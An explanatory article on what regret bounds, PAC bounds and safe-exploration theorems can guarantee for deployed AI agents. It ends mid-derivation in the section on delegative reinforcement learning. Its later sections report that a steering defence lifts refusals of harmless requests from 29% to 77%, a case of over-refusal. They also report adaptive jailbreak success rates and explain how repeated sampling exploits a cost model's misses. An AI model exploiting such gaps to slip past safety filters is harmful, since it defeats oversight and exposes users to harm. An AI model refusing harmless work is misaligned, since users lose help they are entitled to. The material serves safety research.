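# What regret bounds and learning-theoretic guarantees can and cannot say about deployed AI safety

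## What a learning guarantee states

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what an algorithm can infer from data, how much data it needs, and how well it will then predict or act. Its main results are guarantees, which are theorems that bound an algorithm's errors under explicit assumptions. For agents, which are systems that choose one action after another and collect rewards, the usual guarantee is a regret bound. It limits how much less reward the agent earns than some comparison policy. For predictors, such as spam filters, the guarantee limits the share of future cases that the predictor gets wrong. Both kinds predate large language models by decades. They interest people who work on AI safety because a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that no one has tested. How far that coverage extends to a large pretrained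 model in daily use depends on the details of the theorem.

### Regret

The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slang for a slot machine. A player faces $K$ machines, or "arms". At each of $n$ steps the player picks one arm and receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, without seeing what the other arms would have paid. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind: which treatment should the next patient get, given how earlier patients fared? Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the regret after $n$ plays as

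$$\text{regret}(n) \;=\; \max_{a}\,\sum_{t\le n} x_a(t) \;-\; \sum_{t\le n} x_{c_t}(t)$$

where $x_a(t)$ is the reward of arm $a$ at step $t$, the maximum runs over all $K$ arms, and $c_t$ is the arm the player chose at step $t$. The first sum is what the single best arm would have paid over the whole period, and the second is what the player earned. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $n$, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

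The Exp3 algorithm achieves sublinear regret even when an adversary sets the rewards. It assigns each arm a probability and draws the next arm at random accordingly. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the arm it drew, which makes its loss estimates correct on average even though it sees only one arm at a time. Arms with a high estimated total loss become exponentially less likely. The randomness is essential because an adversary can force any deterministic player to have regret of at least $n/2$. If the adversary fixes all rewards in advance, Exp3's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$.

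For two arms and a million steps, this comes to about 1,665 units. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, so as a rule of thumb, square-root regret over a million steps is about 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per step. No algorithm can avoid square-root regret in the worst case. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reproduces a theorem that, for any algorithm, some set of arms gives it an expected regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{24}\sqrt{nK}$.

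Whether 1,000 units of regret is a good result depends on what a unit is. If the bandit picks headlines for a website and a unit is one lost click, losing a thousand clicks in a million visits hardly matters. But if the worst available action ruins the company, the theorem's requirement that rewards lie between 0 and 1 means rescaling them so that ruin counts as one unit, and 1,000 units of regret could then mean a thousand ruins. The same problem affects online training, in which a system keeps learning from the cases it encounters. According to *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, this method gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur, and in some settings one error is enough to cause large-scale harm. Such settings need subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows. *Safe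 Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sets this stricter target for the part of its theory that deals only with avoiding catastrophe.

These bounds also average over repeated runs of the algorithm. In the easier bandit problem, where each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the UCB algorithm always plays the arm whose reward could still plausibly be the highest. Its expected regret grows only with the logarithm of $n$, yet Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the chance of a run whose regret is proportional to $n$ shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows. Bounds for individual runs exist, but they are looser. For a modified Exp3 with two arms and a million steps, the bound that holds with 99% probability is about 16,800 units, ten times the bound on expected regret.

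### Error rates

For a predictor the natural quantity is an error rate. Take a classifier that labels requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Its true error rate $R$ is the chance that it mislabels a new request. Nobody can observe $R$, but anyone can count the share $r$ of errors on a sample of $n$ labelled requests. Assume that the samples, and the new request too, are i.i.d.: each comes independently from one fixed distribution. Then $r$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers, and a classical result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far such an average strays. The chance that $R$ exceeds $r$ by more than $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, sets this chance equal to a chosen failure probability, written $\delta$ here, and solves for $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

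$$R \;\le\; r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the error is at most $\varepsilon$, which here is the right-hand side of the formula. If the classifier mislabels 3% of 10,000 requests, the bound at 99% confidence is about 4.5%. To cut the gap between the bound and the measured error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.1, the evaluator would need about 2.3 million labelled requests.

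The formula holds only for a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the sample. If a developer tries many candidates on the same sample and keeps the best one, it may have won by luck. The standard correction adds up the failure chances of all $M$ candidates, which turns $\ln(1/\delta)$ into $\ln(M/\delta)$. The slack therefore grows with the size of the set of candidates, called the hypothesis class. With a thousand candidates, the slack in the example rises only from 1.5 to 2.4 points. But a small neural network with a million 16-bit parameters is one of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. With 10,000 examples, the formula limits its error rate to roughly 2,350%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

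Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because, although true, it is no better than what random guessing or the worst case already gives. Alquier's condition for avoiding this is that $M$ stay well below $e^n$. For large classes, PAC-Bayes bounds can avoid this problem by replacing $\ln M$ with a measure of how far the learned model lies from a prior, a probability distribution over models that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. That distance can be far smaller than $\ln M$.

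Regret bounds can also be vacuous. When the average rewards of two arms differ by 0.1, one standard bound for UCB limits regret over a million steps to about 830, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse arm. When they differ by only 0.001, the same formula gives a bound of about 83,000, even though always choosing the worse arm would lose only 1,000.

Guarantees also depend on what the class is assumed to contain. Leslie Valiant's work on PAC learning considered the case where some rule in the class labels every example correctly. In this "realizable" case, the learner's error approaches zero as data accumulate. In the "agnostic" case, there may be no perfect rule, so the guarantee compares the learner with the best rule in the class. If the best rule errs on 20% of cases, the guarantee still holds when the learner errs on slightly more than 20%. Agnostic learning is well studied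 for prediction, but much less is known about agents that act when their hypothesis class leaves out the true environment.

### Traps

Square-root regret in the bandit depends on the fact that a bad choice loses at most one unit of reward and leaves every arm available. Many real environments have traps, states that permanently lower the reward an agent can still obtain. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) illustrates the consequence with two environments. In environment 1, action A leads to a state where the reward is low forever, and action B leads to a state where it is high forever. In environment 2 the consequences are reversed, and the agent does not know which environment it is in.

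Let the low reward be 0, the high reward 1, and the horizon $T$ steps. Before its first move, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the environments, so it picks A with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret is $pT$ in environment 1 and $(1-p)T$ in environment 2. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more, which is half a million units over a million steps. Randomizing protects Exp3 from its adversary, but here it only divides the regret between the two environments. Learning does not help either, because the agent discovers which environment it is in too late to use that knowledge. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had already described this case in terms of heaven and hell, and concluded that "no single system can perform well in both environments".

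One response is to give the agent a prior over environments and ask it to do well on average. Its behaviour then depends heavily on the prior. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, which no computer could run, weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and maximises expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) built a prior under which deviating from a given policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. With that prior, AIXI follows the policy, whatever that policy is, as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold. Because AIXI never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have had that result.

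Many papers nevertheless prove sublinear regret in Markov decision processes (MDPs), models of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Plaut and colleagues group these papers by the assumptions they rely on. Some assume that the agent periodically returns to a starting state. If it does so every 1,000 steps, a fatal first choice adds at most 1,000 units of regret, and the agent then restarts knowing what to avoid. Others assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy notes that the known efficient learning algorithms for MDPs depend on this condition, and that it fails if the agent can jump off a cliff. Without it, it is NP-hard even to approximate the policy that is best on average over a handful of known, deterministic candidate environments.

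A less visible device is to redefine regret so that the analyst compares the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent actually reached, without asking whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. An agent in hell then scores perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Hutter himself made this change right after the heaven and hell example. His weaker measure counts the fatal choice as one wrong decision instead of a loss of $T$ units, which he thought "in a sense" fairer to an agent that had no information. That seems right as a judgement of the agent's reasoning, but over a million steps it understates the loss to whoever relied on the agent by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy a related notion, weak asymptotic optimality, by steering into traps. Even in bandits, the meaning of regret becomes unclear once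 rewards depend on the player's earlier choices, because a player who had stuck to one arm would have met different rewards from those in the formula.

### Four things to read off a guarantee

To judge a learning guarantee, a reader needs to know what quantity it bounds, what process it assumes generates the data, which class of models or environments it covers, and how large the bound is with realistic numbers.

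The first thing to check is which quantity a guarantee concerns, because an impressive property may not rule out any policy. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever. The size of a bound also needs checking, even when the rest of the guarantee is sound. Kosoy describes an environment without traps in which the agent must type a password of $n$ bits and starts over after each mistake. The agent can learn the password, but only in a time of order $2^n$, which for 40 bits is about a trillion attempts. A regret bound that covers this environment can be correct but irrelevant to anything that happens during a system's working life.

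The same four items apply differently at each stage of a language model's life cycle. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. UK AISI describes this as simple update rules that run for millions of steps over billions of parameters. The quantity under control is prediction loss on text, which does not directly measure harm. The i.i.d. assumption is tolerable for whole documents but false for successive words within one. Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that nobody has a mathematical description of the class of functions that neural networks actually learn.

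In post-training, the developer adjusts the network to follow human preferences and often trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of its outputs. The quantity is now a score from raters or from a model of their judgements. The data process also changes, because the network generates the answers it learns from, so their distribution shifts as the network improves.

The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. The PAC formula for a single fixed predictor fits this stage well, because a frozen model is one predictor however many parameters it has. An evaluator who tests it on a fresh random sample of its traffic can therefore leave the $\ln M$ term out of the bound. The bound covers the kind of traffic sampled, and it stops applying when users bring new kinds of request or an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails. Regret theorems fit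 a frozen model less well, since most of them describe an agent that keeps learning, and a frozen model adapts only through the text in its context.

Finally, a company may run the model as an agent. Software executes the model's outputs as commands, for example to run code or send an email, and feeds the results back as new text. Each action now affects the situations that follow, and some actions are irreversible. The assumption that errors are recoverable was harmless in a simulator that restarts on demand, but it matters most for an agent.

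### What a proof leaves to check

Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of safe agents, defends proofs in a way that accounts for this uneven fit. Kosoy argues that a proof that some AI design is aligned would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, though it would not bring absolute confidence. That is better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Somebody still has to verify that the assumptions hold in the actual system, which may take physics or cognitive science as well as mathematics.

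Petillo raised the alternative of studying the systems people use, looking for patterns in the data, and revising the theory when new data contradict it. Kosoy replied that measurements do not extrapolate reliably without a theory behind them. A trend can hold until behaviour changes abruptly, and the correction may come too late. This is a fair reason to want a theory, but Kosoy concedes that deep learning still lacks a good one.

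Proofs are becoming easier to produce. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026, including the Unique Games Conjecture. But software that checks a proof does not check whether the proof's assumptions hold in a product.

The reduction Kosoy describes is therefore most useful when the assumption is easier to check than the conclusion, and some assumptions are a good deal easier to check than others. An evaluator can satisfy the i.i.d. condition for last month's conversations by sampling them at random from the logs. A company can make errors reversible inside a sandbox by restoring a saved copy, but it cannot do this for an email that has reached its recipient. Realizability for a large neural network is harder to check than either, because without a description of the hypothesis class there is no precise statement to check yet.

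## Safe exploration theorems

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid traps, so theorems about safe exploration assume it has some knowledge in advance. Usually it knows at least one safe action and that similar actions have similar consequences. It can then explore outwards from the safe action, trying only actions that its measurements so far show to be safe with high probability.

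### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. Each electrode setting $x$ has an unknown benefit $f(x)$, and settings with a benefit below some threshold $h$ are often painful. SafeOpt looks for a setting with a high benefit without ever trying one whose benefit is below $h$. It starts from a small "seed set" of settings the therapist already knows are safe.

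Each trial gives a noisy measurement of $f$. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a probability distribution over smooth functions, and it gives every setting, tried or untried, a predicted benefit $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation is small near settings that SafeOpt has tried and large far from them. At trial $t$ the algorithm computes the interval

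$$\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

for every setting, where $\beta_t$ controls the width. The lower end of the interval, $\ell_t(x)$, is a pessimistic estimate of the benefit. SafeOpt also assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between settings. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

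$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

If $h$ is 0, $L$ is 2 and the pessimistic estimate at $x$ is 0.6, then every setting within a distance of 0.3 is safe. In a less conservative variant, a setting also counts as safe when its own pessimistic estimate is above $h$.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings near the edge whose measurement could enlarge the set. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. With the same probability, after finitely many trials it finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could have reached safely. The algorithm cannot reach a better setting if a dangerous region separates it from the safe set.

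The proof depends on the intervals containing the true $f$. To make sure of this, the theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,I_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ bounds the squared norm of $f$ in the function space associated with the Gaussian process, which roughly measures how large and how jagged $f$ is. $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about $f$. With $B$ and $I_t$ both equal to 1 and a failure probability of 1%, the interval at the thirtieth trial extends about 390 standard deviations to each side, so wide that the algorithm would hardly ever leave its seed set.

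In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used 2 standard deviations instead when they ran a modified SafeOpt on a small, real four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone tilts in response to its position error and its speed, by choosing among 10,000 combinations, some of them certain to cause a crash. In each five-second trial the drone had to move one metre. Starting from gains that flew stably but badly, the algorithm ran 30 trials, found a fast and smooth response, and never tried gains that scored below the safety threshold. A standard optimiser without the safety rule would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

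The assumptions suited this drone well. The team had a stable controller to start from. Performance changed gradually with the gains, and the measured curve was close to the quadratic that linear control theory predicts. Overhead cameras recorded every flight, so the team had a score within seconds. Each trial was a fresh attempt at the same manoeuvre, so bad gains in one trial did not change the conditions of the next.

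The drone experiment departed from the theorem in the width of its confidence intervals. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms they know of replaced the theorem's intervals with a rule of thumb, usually 2 standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. The drone's 30 clean trials are good evidence that the method works on that drone, but the theorem did not guarantee their safety.

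A newer formula gives intervals only slightly wider than the rule of thumb and restores the proof, provided the user supplies a valid $B$. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their simulations, setting $B$ too low led to significant safety violations. Their longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), warns that setting $B$ very high as a precaution does not work either, because the algorithm can then run out of new settings it is allowed to try. The paper proposes a variant whose safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound on the measurement noise. Engineers can often work out $L$ from physics or a good simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead presents an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, and proves that the algorithm is safe.

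### Keeping a way back

An agent that moves through an environment faces a danger that SafeOpt can ignore. It may enter a harmless state from which every exit is dangerous. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent may enter a new state only if three things hold:

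- the pessimistic estimate puts the state above the safety threshold;
- one action leads to it from the states the agent already considers safe;
- a path leads from it back to those states without leaving safe ground.

The theorem then matches SafeOpt's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and it explores every state it can certify as safe and returnable at the chosen accuracy.

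Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation built on elevation data from Mars. A rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres that includes a crater it could not climb out of. The real rover they modelled can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, so they set a cautious limit of 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and kept out of the crater. When they removed the return condition, the rover soon got stuck. With the return condition but no slope limit, it drove over the crater's edge. They too set the interval width by rule of thumb.

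SafeMDP avoids the problem of heaven and hell because the agent knows where every action leads. It does not know which places are safe, but it can trace the route back before it moves. This caution reduces the reward it collects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports that, in another simulation on Martian terrain, SafeMDP collected 34% of the reward of an agent that knew all safety values and rewards from the start. Part of the gap arises because SafeMDP aims to explore rather than maximise reward.

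### Limits on expected cost

SafeOpt and SafeMDP check finite lists of settings or states, which becomes impractical for a neural network that controls a robot with dozens of changing variables. Researchers who train such networks more often use a constrained MDP, which adds a second signal, called a cost, and a limit $d$. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost, $J_C$, at or below $d$. This total discounts future costs by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.

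A limit on an expectation is weaker than SafeOpt's threshold. Suppose an irreversible accident counts as 1,000 units and the limit is 1. Without discounting, a policy that causes the accident in one run in a thousand satisfies the constraint.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trains a neural network under such a limit in small steps. At each step it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. It also restricts how far the new policy may move from the old one, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. Call this maximum step size $\eta$. The estimates come from states that the old policy visited, while the new policy will visit somewhat different ones, so the true cost can exceed $d$. Achiam and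 colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,a}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $a$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the worst possible total cost is 100. If the step size is 0.01 and $a=1$, the theorem allows the policy to exceed its limit by about 1,400, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a step size of about five billionths. Achiam and colleagues recognized this difficulty and described a stricter update that provably respects the limit at every step. That update moves too slowly to be practical, so CPO approximates it.

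The CPO implementation adds further approximations, because it estimates costs from samples and treats them as linear near the current policy. It sometimes takes a step that violates the constraint, so Achiam and colleagues included a recovery step that only reduces the cost. In simulations, CPO with these additions trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid while keeping costs close to the limit throughout. A competing method, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it earlier in training.

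Researchers still needed a common way to count violations during training, so in November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a collection of simulated environments. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and compared several algorithms. The benchmark showed the limits of CPO, whose bound on each update had not been enough to settle which algorithm to use. Achiam afterwards took the research in a different direction.

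### Agents that write code or send messages

Safe exploration theorems assume a safe starting point, a smooth safety function, observable safety costs, and either resets or a known way back to a safe state. Their guarantees cover a language-model agent that repairs a company's software, or one that answers its customers by email, only if these assumptions hold for that agent.

A safe starting point is the easiest of these to supply. The coding agent can begin with commands that only read files, and the email agent can write drafts for a person to send. The drone's starting gains were safe in every trial because the task never changed, but the safety of a command depends on where the agent runs it. Printing a configuration file that contains passwords is harmless on a private machine but leaks them if the output goes to a public log. The seed set must therefore pair actions with situations,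 and an agent in general use keeps meeting new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe other theorems that require even more prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a complete policy known to be safe.

Safety is not a smooth function of text under any obvious measure of distance. The command `rm -r build/*` empties one folder, but adding a space gives `rm -r build /*`, which starts deleting everything the agent has permission to delete. Similarly, "We can now refund you" and "we can not refund you" differ by one letter. Turchetta and colleagues use a discontinuous safety function as their example of a case where no algorithm can ensure safety without prior knowledge. A developer could instead measure distance between the network's internal representations of two commands, where the dangerous one may lie far from the harmless one. The developer would then have to show that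 commands close together in that space are about equally safe, which is much harder than showing how a controller gain affects a drone.

The agent must also be able to observe the harm it causes. SafeOpt's theorem allows for noisy measurements only if the errors average to zero. A failing software test reveals a crash within seconds, but a security hole can go unnoticed for months, during which the agent records no harm. It also records no harm when a customer acts on wrong advice and never writes back. These errors all understate the harm, so more data makes the agent more confident that its harmful actions are safe.

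The coding agent and the email agent differ most clearly in whether they can reset. The coding agent can reset completely inside a sandbox, but it hardly needs a safe exploration theorem there because its mistakes do no harm. It needs one when somebody installs the finished code, and by then it can no longer reset. The email agent can't reset at all. SafeMDP's return path can't replace resets, because the email agent would have to know in advance how each recipient will respond. Letting the agent ask a person for help supplies some of this knowledge, but that requires different theorems.

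### Guarantees for generated text

Two recent methods prove something about text by learning the safety function from labelled examples. BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present in *Barrier Steering*, adapts a tool from robotics called a control barrier function. This is a function $b$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A robot's engineers can often write it down, for example as the distance to a wall minus a margin. Tran and colleagues instead train a small network to compute $b$ from a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model at each token. As the model generates text, BarrierSteer checks each hidden state $h$ and, where necessary, makes the smallest change to its movement $u$ that satisfies

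$$\nabla b(h)\cdot u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0$$

The inequality limits how fast a safe state may approach the boundary and forces an unsafe state back towards it. Over a short step, and under a simple approximation of the model's dynamics, the theorem guarantees that a safe state stays safe and an unsafe one moves towards the safe region at an exponential rate.

Safety here means that the learned $b$ is positive. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if the learned function captures the intended property, and that it does not provide "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". Their measurements are consistent with this. On the language model Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer cut the average success rate of nine known kinds of attack from 51% to under 1%. An adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defence, succeeded 20% of the time, down from 74%. On Gemma-2-9B,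 the known attacks never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time.

A higher $\alpha$ protects better against the adaptive attack but makes the model overcautious, like some versions of SafeOpt. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. However, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 29% to 77%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

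*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims safety "almost surely", which means with probability one. It treats text generation as a constrained MDP in which each token is an action. A separate network, the cost model, scores the growing response for harm, and each response has a fixed cost budget. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining budget, and in the theory a response that exceeds the budget incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget would therefore have an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite almost surely stays within it.

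The argument is sound, but it requires that such a policy exists and that the developer finds it. InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and searches among sampled continuations, with a trained network predicting which will stay within budget. It kept 91.04% of responses within budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training.

Even the perfect score means only that the cost model found no response too harmful. The theorem rules out responses that the cost model flags, but not harmful ones that it misses. Suppose that a fifth of a model's responses are harmful, and that the cost model misses 5% of the harmful ones and never flags a harmless one. If the developer discards every flagged response, the measured safety rate is 100%, but about 1.2% of the remaining responses are harmful.

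Searching over many responses can make a miss more likely. If a prompt leads the model to produce 100 candidate responses, all harmful, and the cost model misses each one independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Users who write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, look for these misses on purpose. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee still holds against such users.

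## Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent that cannot tell which actions are traps may be able to delegate the decision to someone who can. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that does this. The bound does not assume resets or a trap-free environment, and Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for agents that ask for help. Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery and steering a spacecraft, where a fatal mistake is unacceptable and no simulator is accurate enough to train in. People can already do these tasks, but much of what they know is intuitive and hard to write down as a safety constraint, so the agent learns it by watching them.

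### The sane advisor

In each round, the agent observes the current state and either acts or delegates to a trusted advisor. If it delegates, the advisor picks the action, which affects the environment as if the agent had picked it. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the next state.

The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities of an MDP and the probability that the advisor would take each action in each state. The agent knows the reward of every state in advance, so it is uncertain only about the transitions and the advisor's behavior. One of the hypotheses must be exactly true, which is the realizability assumption.

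The theorem also needs a competent advisor. Call an action safe if taking it does not reduce the value that the agent can still obtain in the long run. Kosoy calls an advisor $\varepsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- the advisor takes only safe actions;
- with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the advisor takes a particular action that is optimal for long-term planning.

The second condition requires very little skill. Suppose eight of ten actions are safe and one of the eight is optimal. An advisor who picks among the eight at random takes the optimal one 12.5% of the time, and so is sane for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would avoid every trap but do no better than chance among the safe actions. To achieve low regret, it must learn to outperform its advisor.

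Kosoy had begun with a more demanding model, delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), in which only the advisor sees the rewards. DIRL required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) weakened this requirement for the case where the agent sees the rewards too.

### The algorithm

The agent divides time into intervals of $T$ steps and follows a variant of posterior sampling, a standard method in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

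1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and works out the optimal policy for it.
2. In each round it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take that action in the current state according to every hypothesis still on the list, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
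4. It deletes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

Kosoy's variant of heaven and hell has two possible environments. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every time and action $b$ leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose the first environment is the true one and the agent happens to draw it, so it plans to take $a$. A sane advisor in the second environment would never take $a$, so the action fails the test and the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the second environment, and from then on the agent takes $a$ by itself, having lost no reward by delegating.

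Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. But the agent may delete the true hypothesis, and after that the test no longer keeps it out of traps. Averaged over which hypothesis is true, the chance of deleting the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$.

Kosoy's algorithm also avoids a hard computational problem. A Bayes-optimal agent would maximise its expected reward averaged over all hypotheses, so it would have to plan many moves ahead, weighing what each action might reveal against the chance that the action is fatal. This planning problem becomes NP-hard even to approximate once traps are possible, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that it stays so even when there are only a few hypotheses, each with a small number of states. Kosoy's algorithm plans for one hypothesis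 at a time, which is ordinary planning in a known MDP and takes time polynomial in the number of states. The advisor makes the moves that the agent cannot yet show to be safe.

An agent without an advisor still faces the hard problem. Kosoy suggests trying to prove how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate Bayes-optimal planning. Computer scientists had conjectured answers for many other NP-hard problems. Such a proof would be less likely if Bayes-optimal planning were PSPACE-hard, a level of difficulty that most researchers believe lies above NP. Kosoy also suggests an approach similar to SafeMDP, in which the agent expands a set of known safe actions and competes only with the best policy it could have discovered this way. With a realistic range of hypotheses, though, the agent could establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

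### The regret bound

The agent discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Rewards more than a few multiples of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away hardly count, so $H$ serves as the horizon. Kosoy multiplies total regret by $1-\gamma$ to obtain a normalised regret between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then whichever hypothesis is true,

$$\text{normalised regret} \;<\; C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}, \qquad \Xi = \left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}$$

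Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem and whose value Kosoy does not give. The remaining symbol, $\bar t$, measures how much a recoverable error costs, roughly in units of reward. For a single hypothesis with optimal value $V(s,\theta)$ in state $s$ under discount factor $\theta$, the cost is

$$t = \max_s \sup_{\theta\in(\gamma,1)} \left|\frac{dV(s,\theta)}{d\theta}\right|$$

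and $\bar t$ is its average over the list. It is small when the environment soon settles into the same long-run pattern wherever the agent starts.

Without the normalisation, total regret grows as the three-quarter power of the horizon. It is therefore sublinear, although it grows faster than the square-root regret of a bandit. A second inequality limits how often the agent asks for help. If $B$ is the regret bound above, then for any number $K$,

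$$\Pr[\text{more than } K \text{ delegations}] \;\le\; B + \frac{C}{K}\left(H\,N^6\left(|A|+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^3(\ln N)^3\right)^{1/4}$$

The proof rests on how much the agent learns each time it delegates. Suppose its planned action has failed the test. Then the hypothesis it is following has probability at least $\eta$ and implies that the advisor takes that action more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Another hypothesis, also with probability at least $\eta$, implies that the advisor never takes it. The advisor's choice therefore helps to tell these hypotheses apart, and Kosoy shows that it provides, on average, information of order $\eta\varepsilon$. With $N$ hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, or about 2.3 for ten hypotheses. So the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$, however long the agent runs.

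As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the test is one that the real advisor might take, and a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The agent's errors are then all recoverable. If it follows a wrong hypothesis for an interval, either it earns as much as it would have under the true one, or its rewards differ from what the true hypothesis would have brought and the difference is evidence. Let $x = T\ln N/H$, which is the agent's initial uncertainty times the fraction of the horizon that one interval fills. Adding up the losses then gives a bound on the average regret over the $N$ hypotheses:

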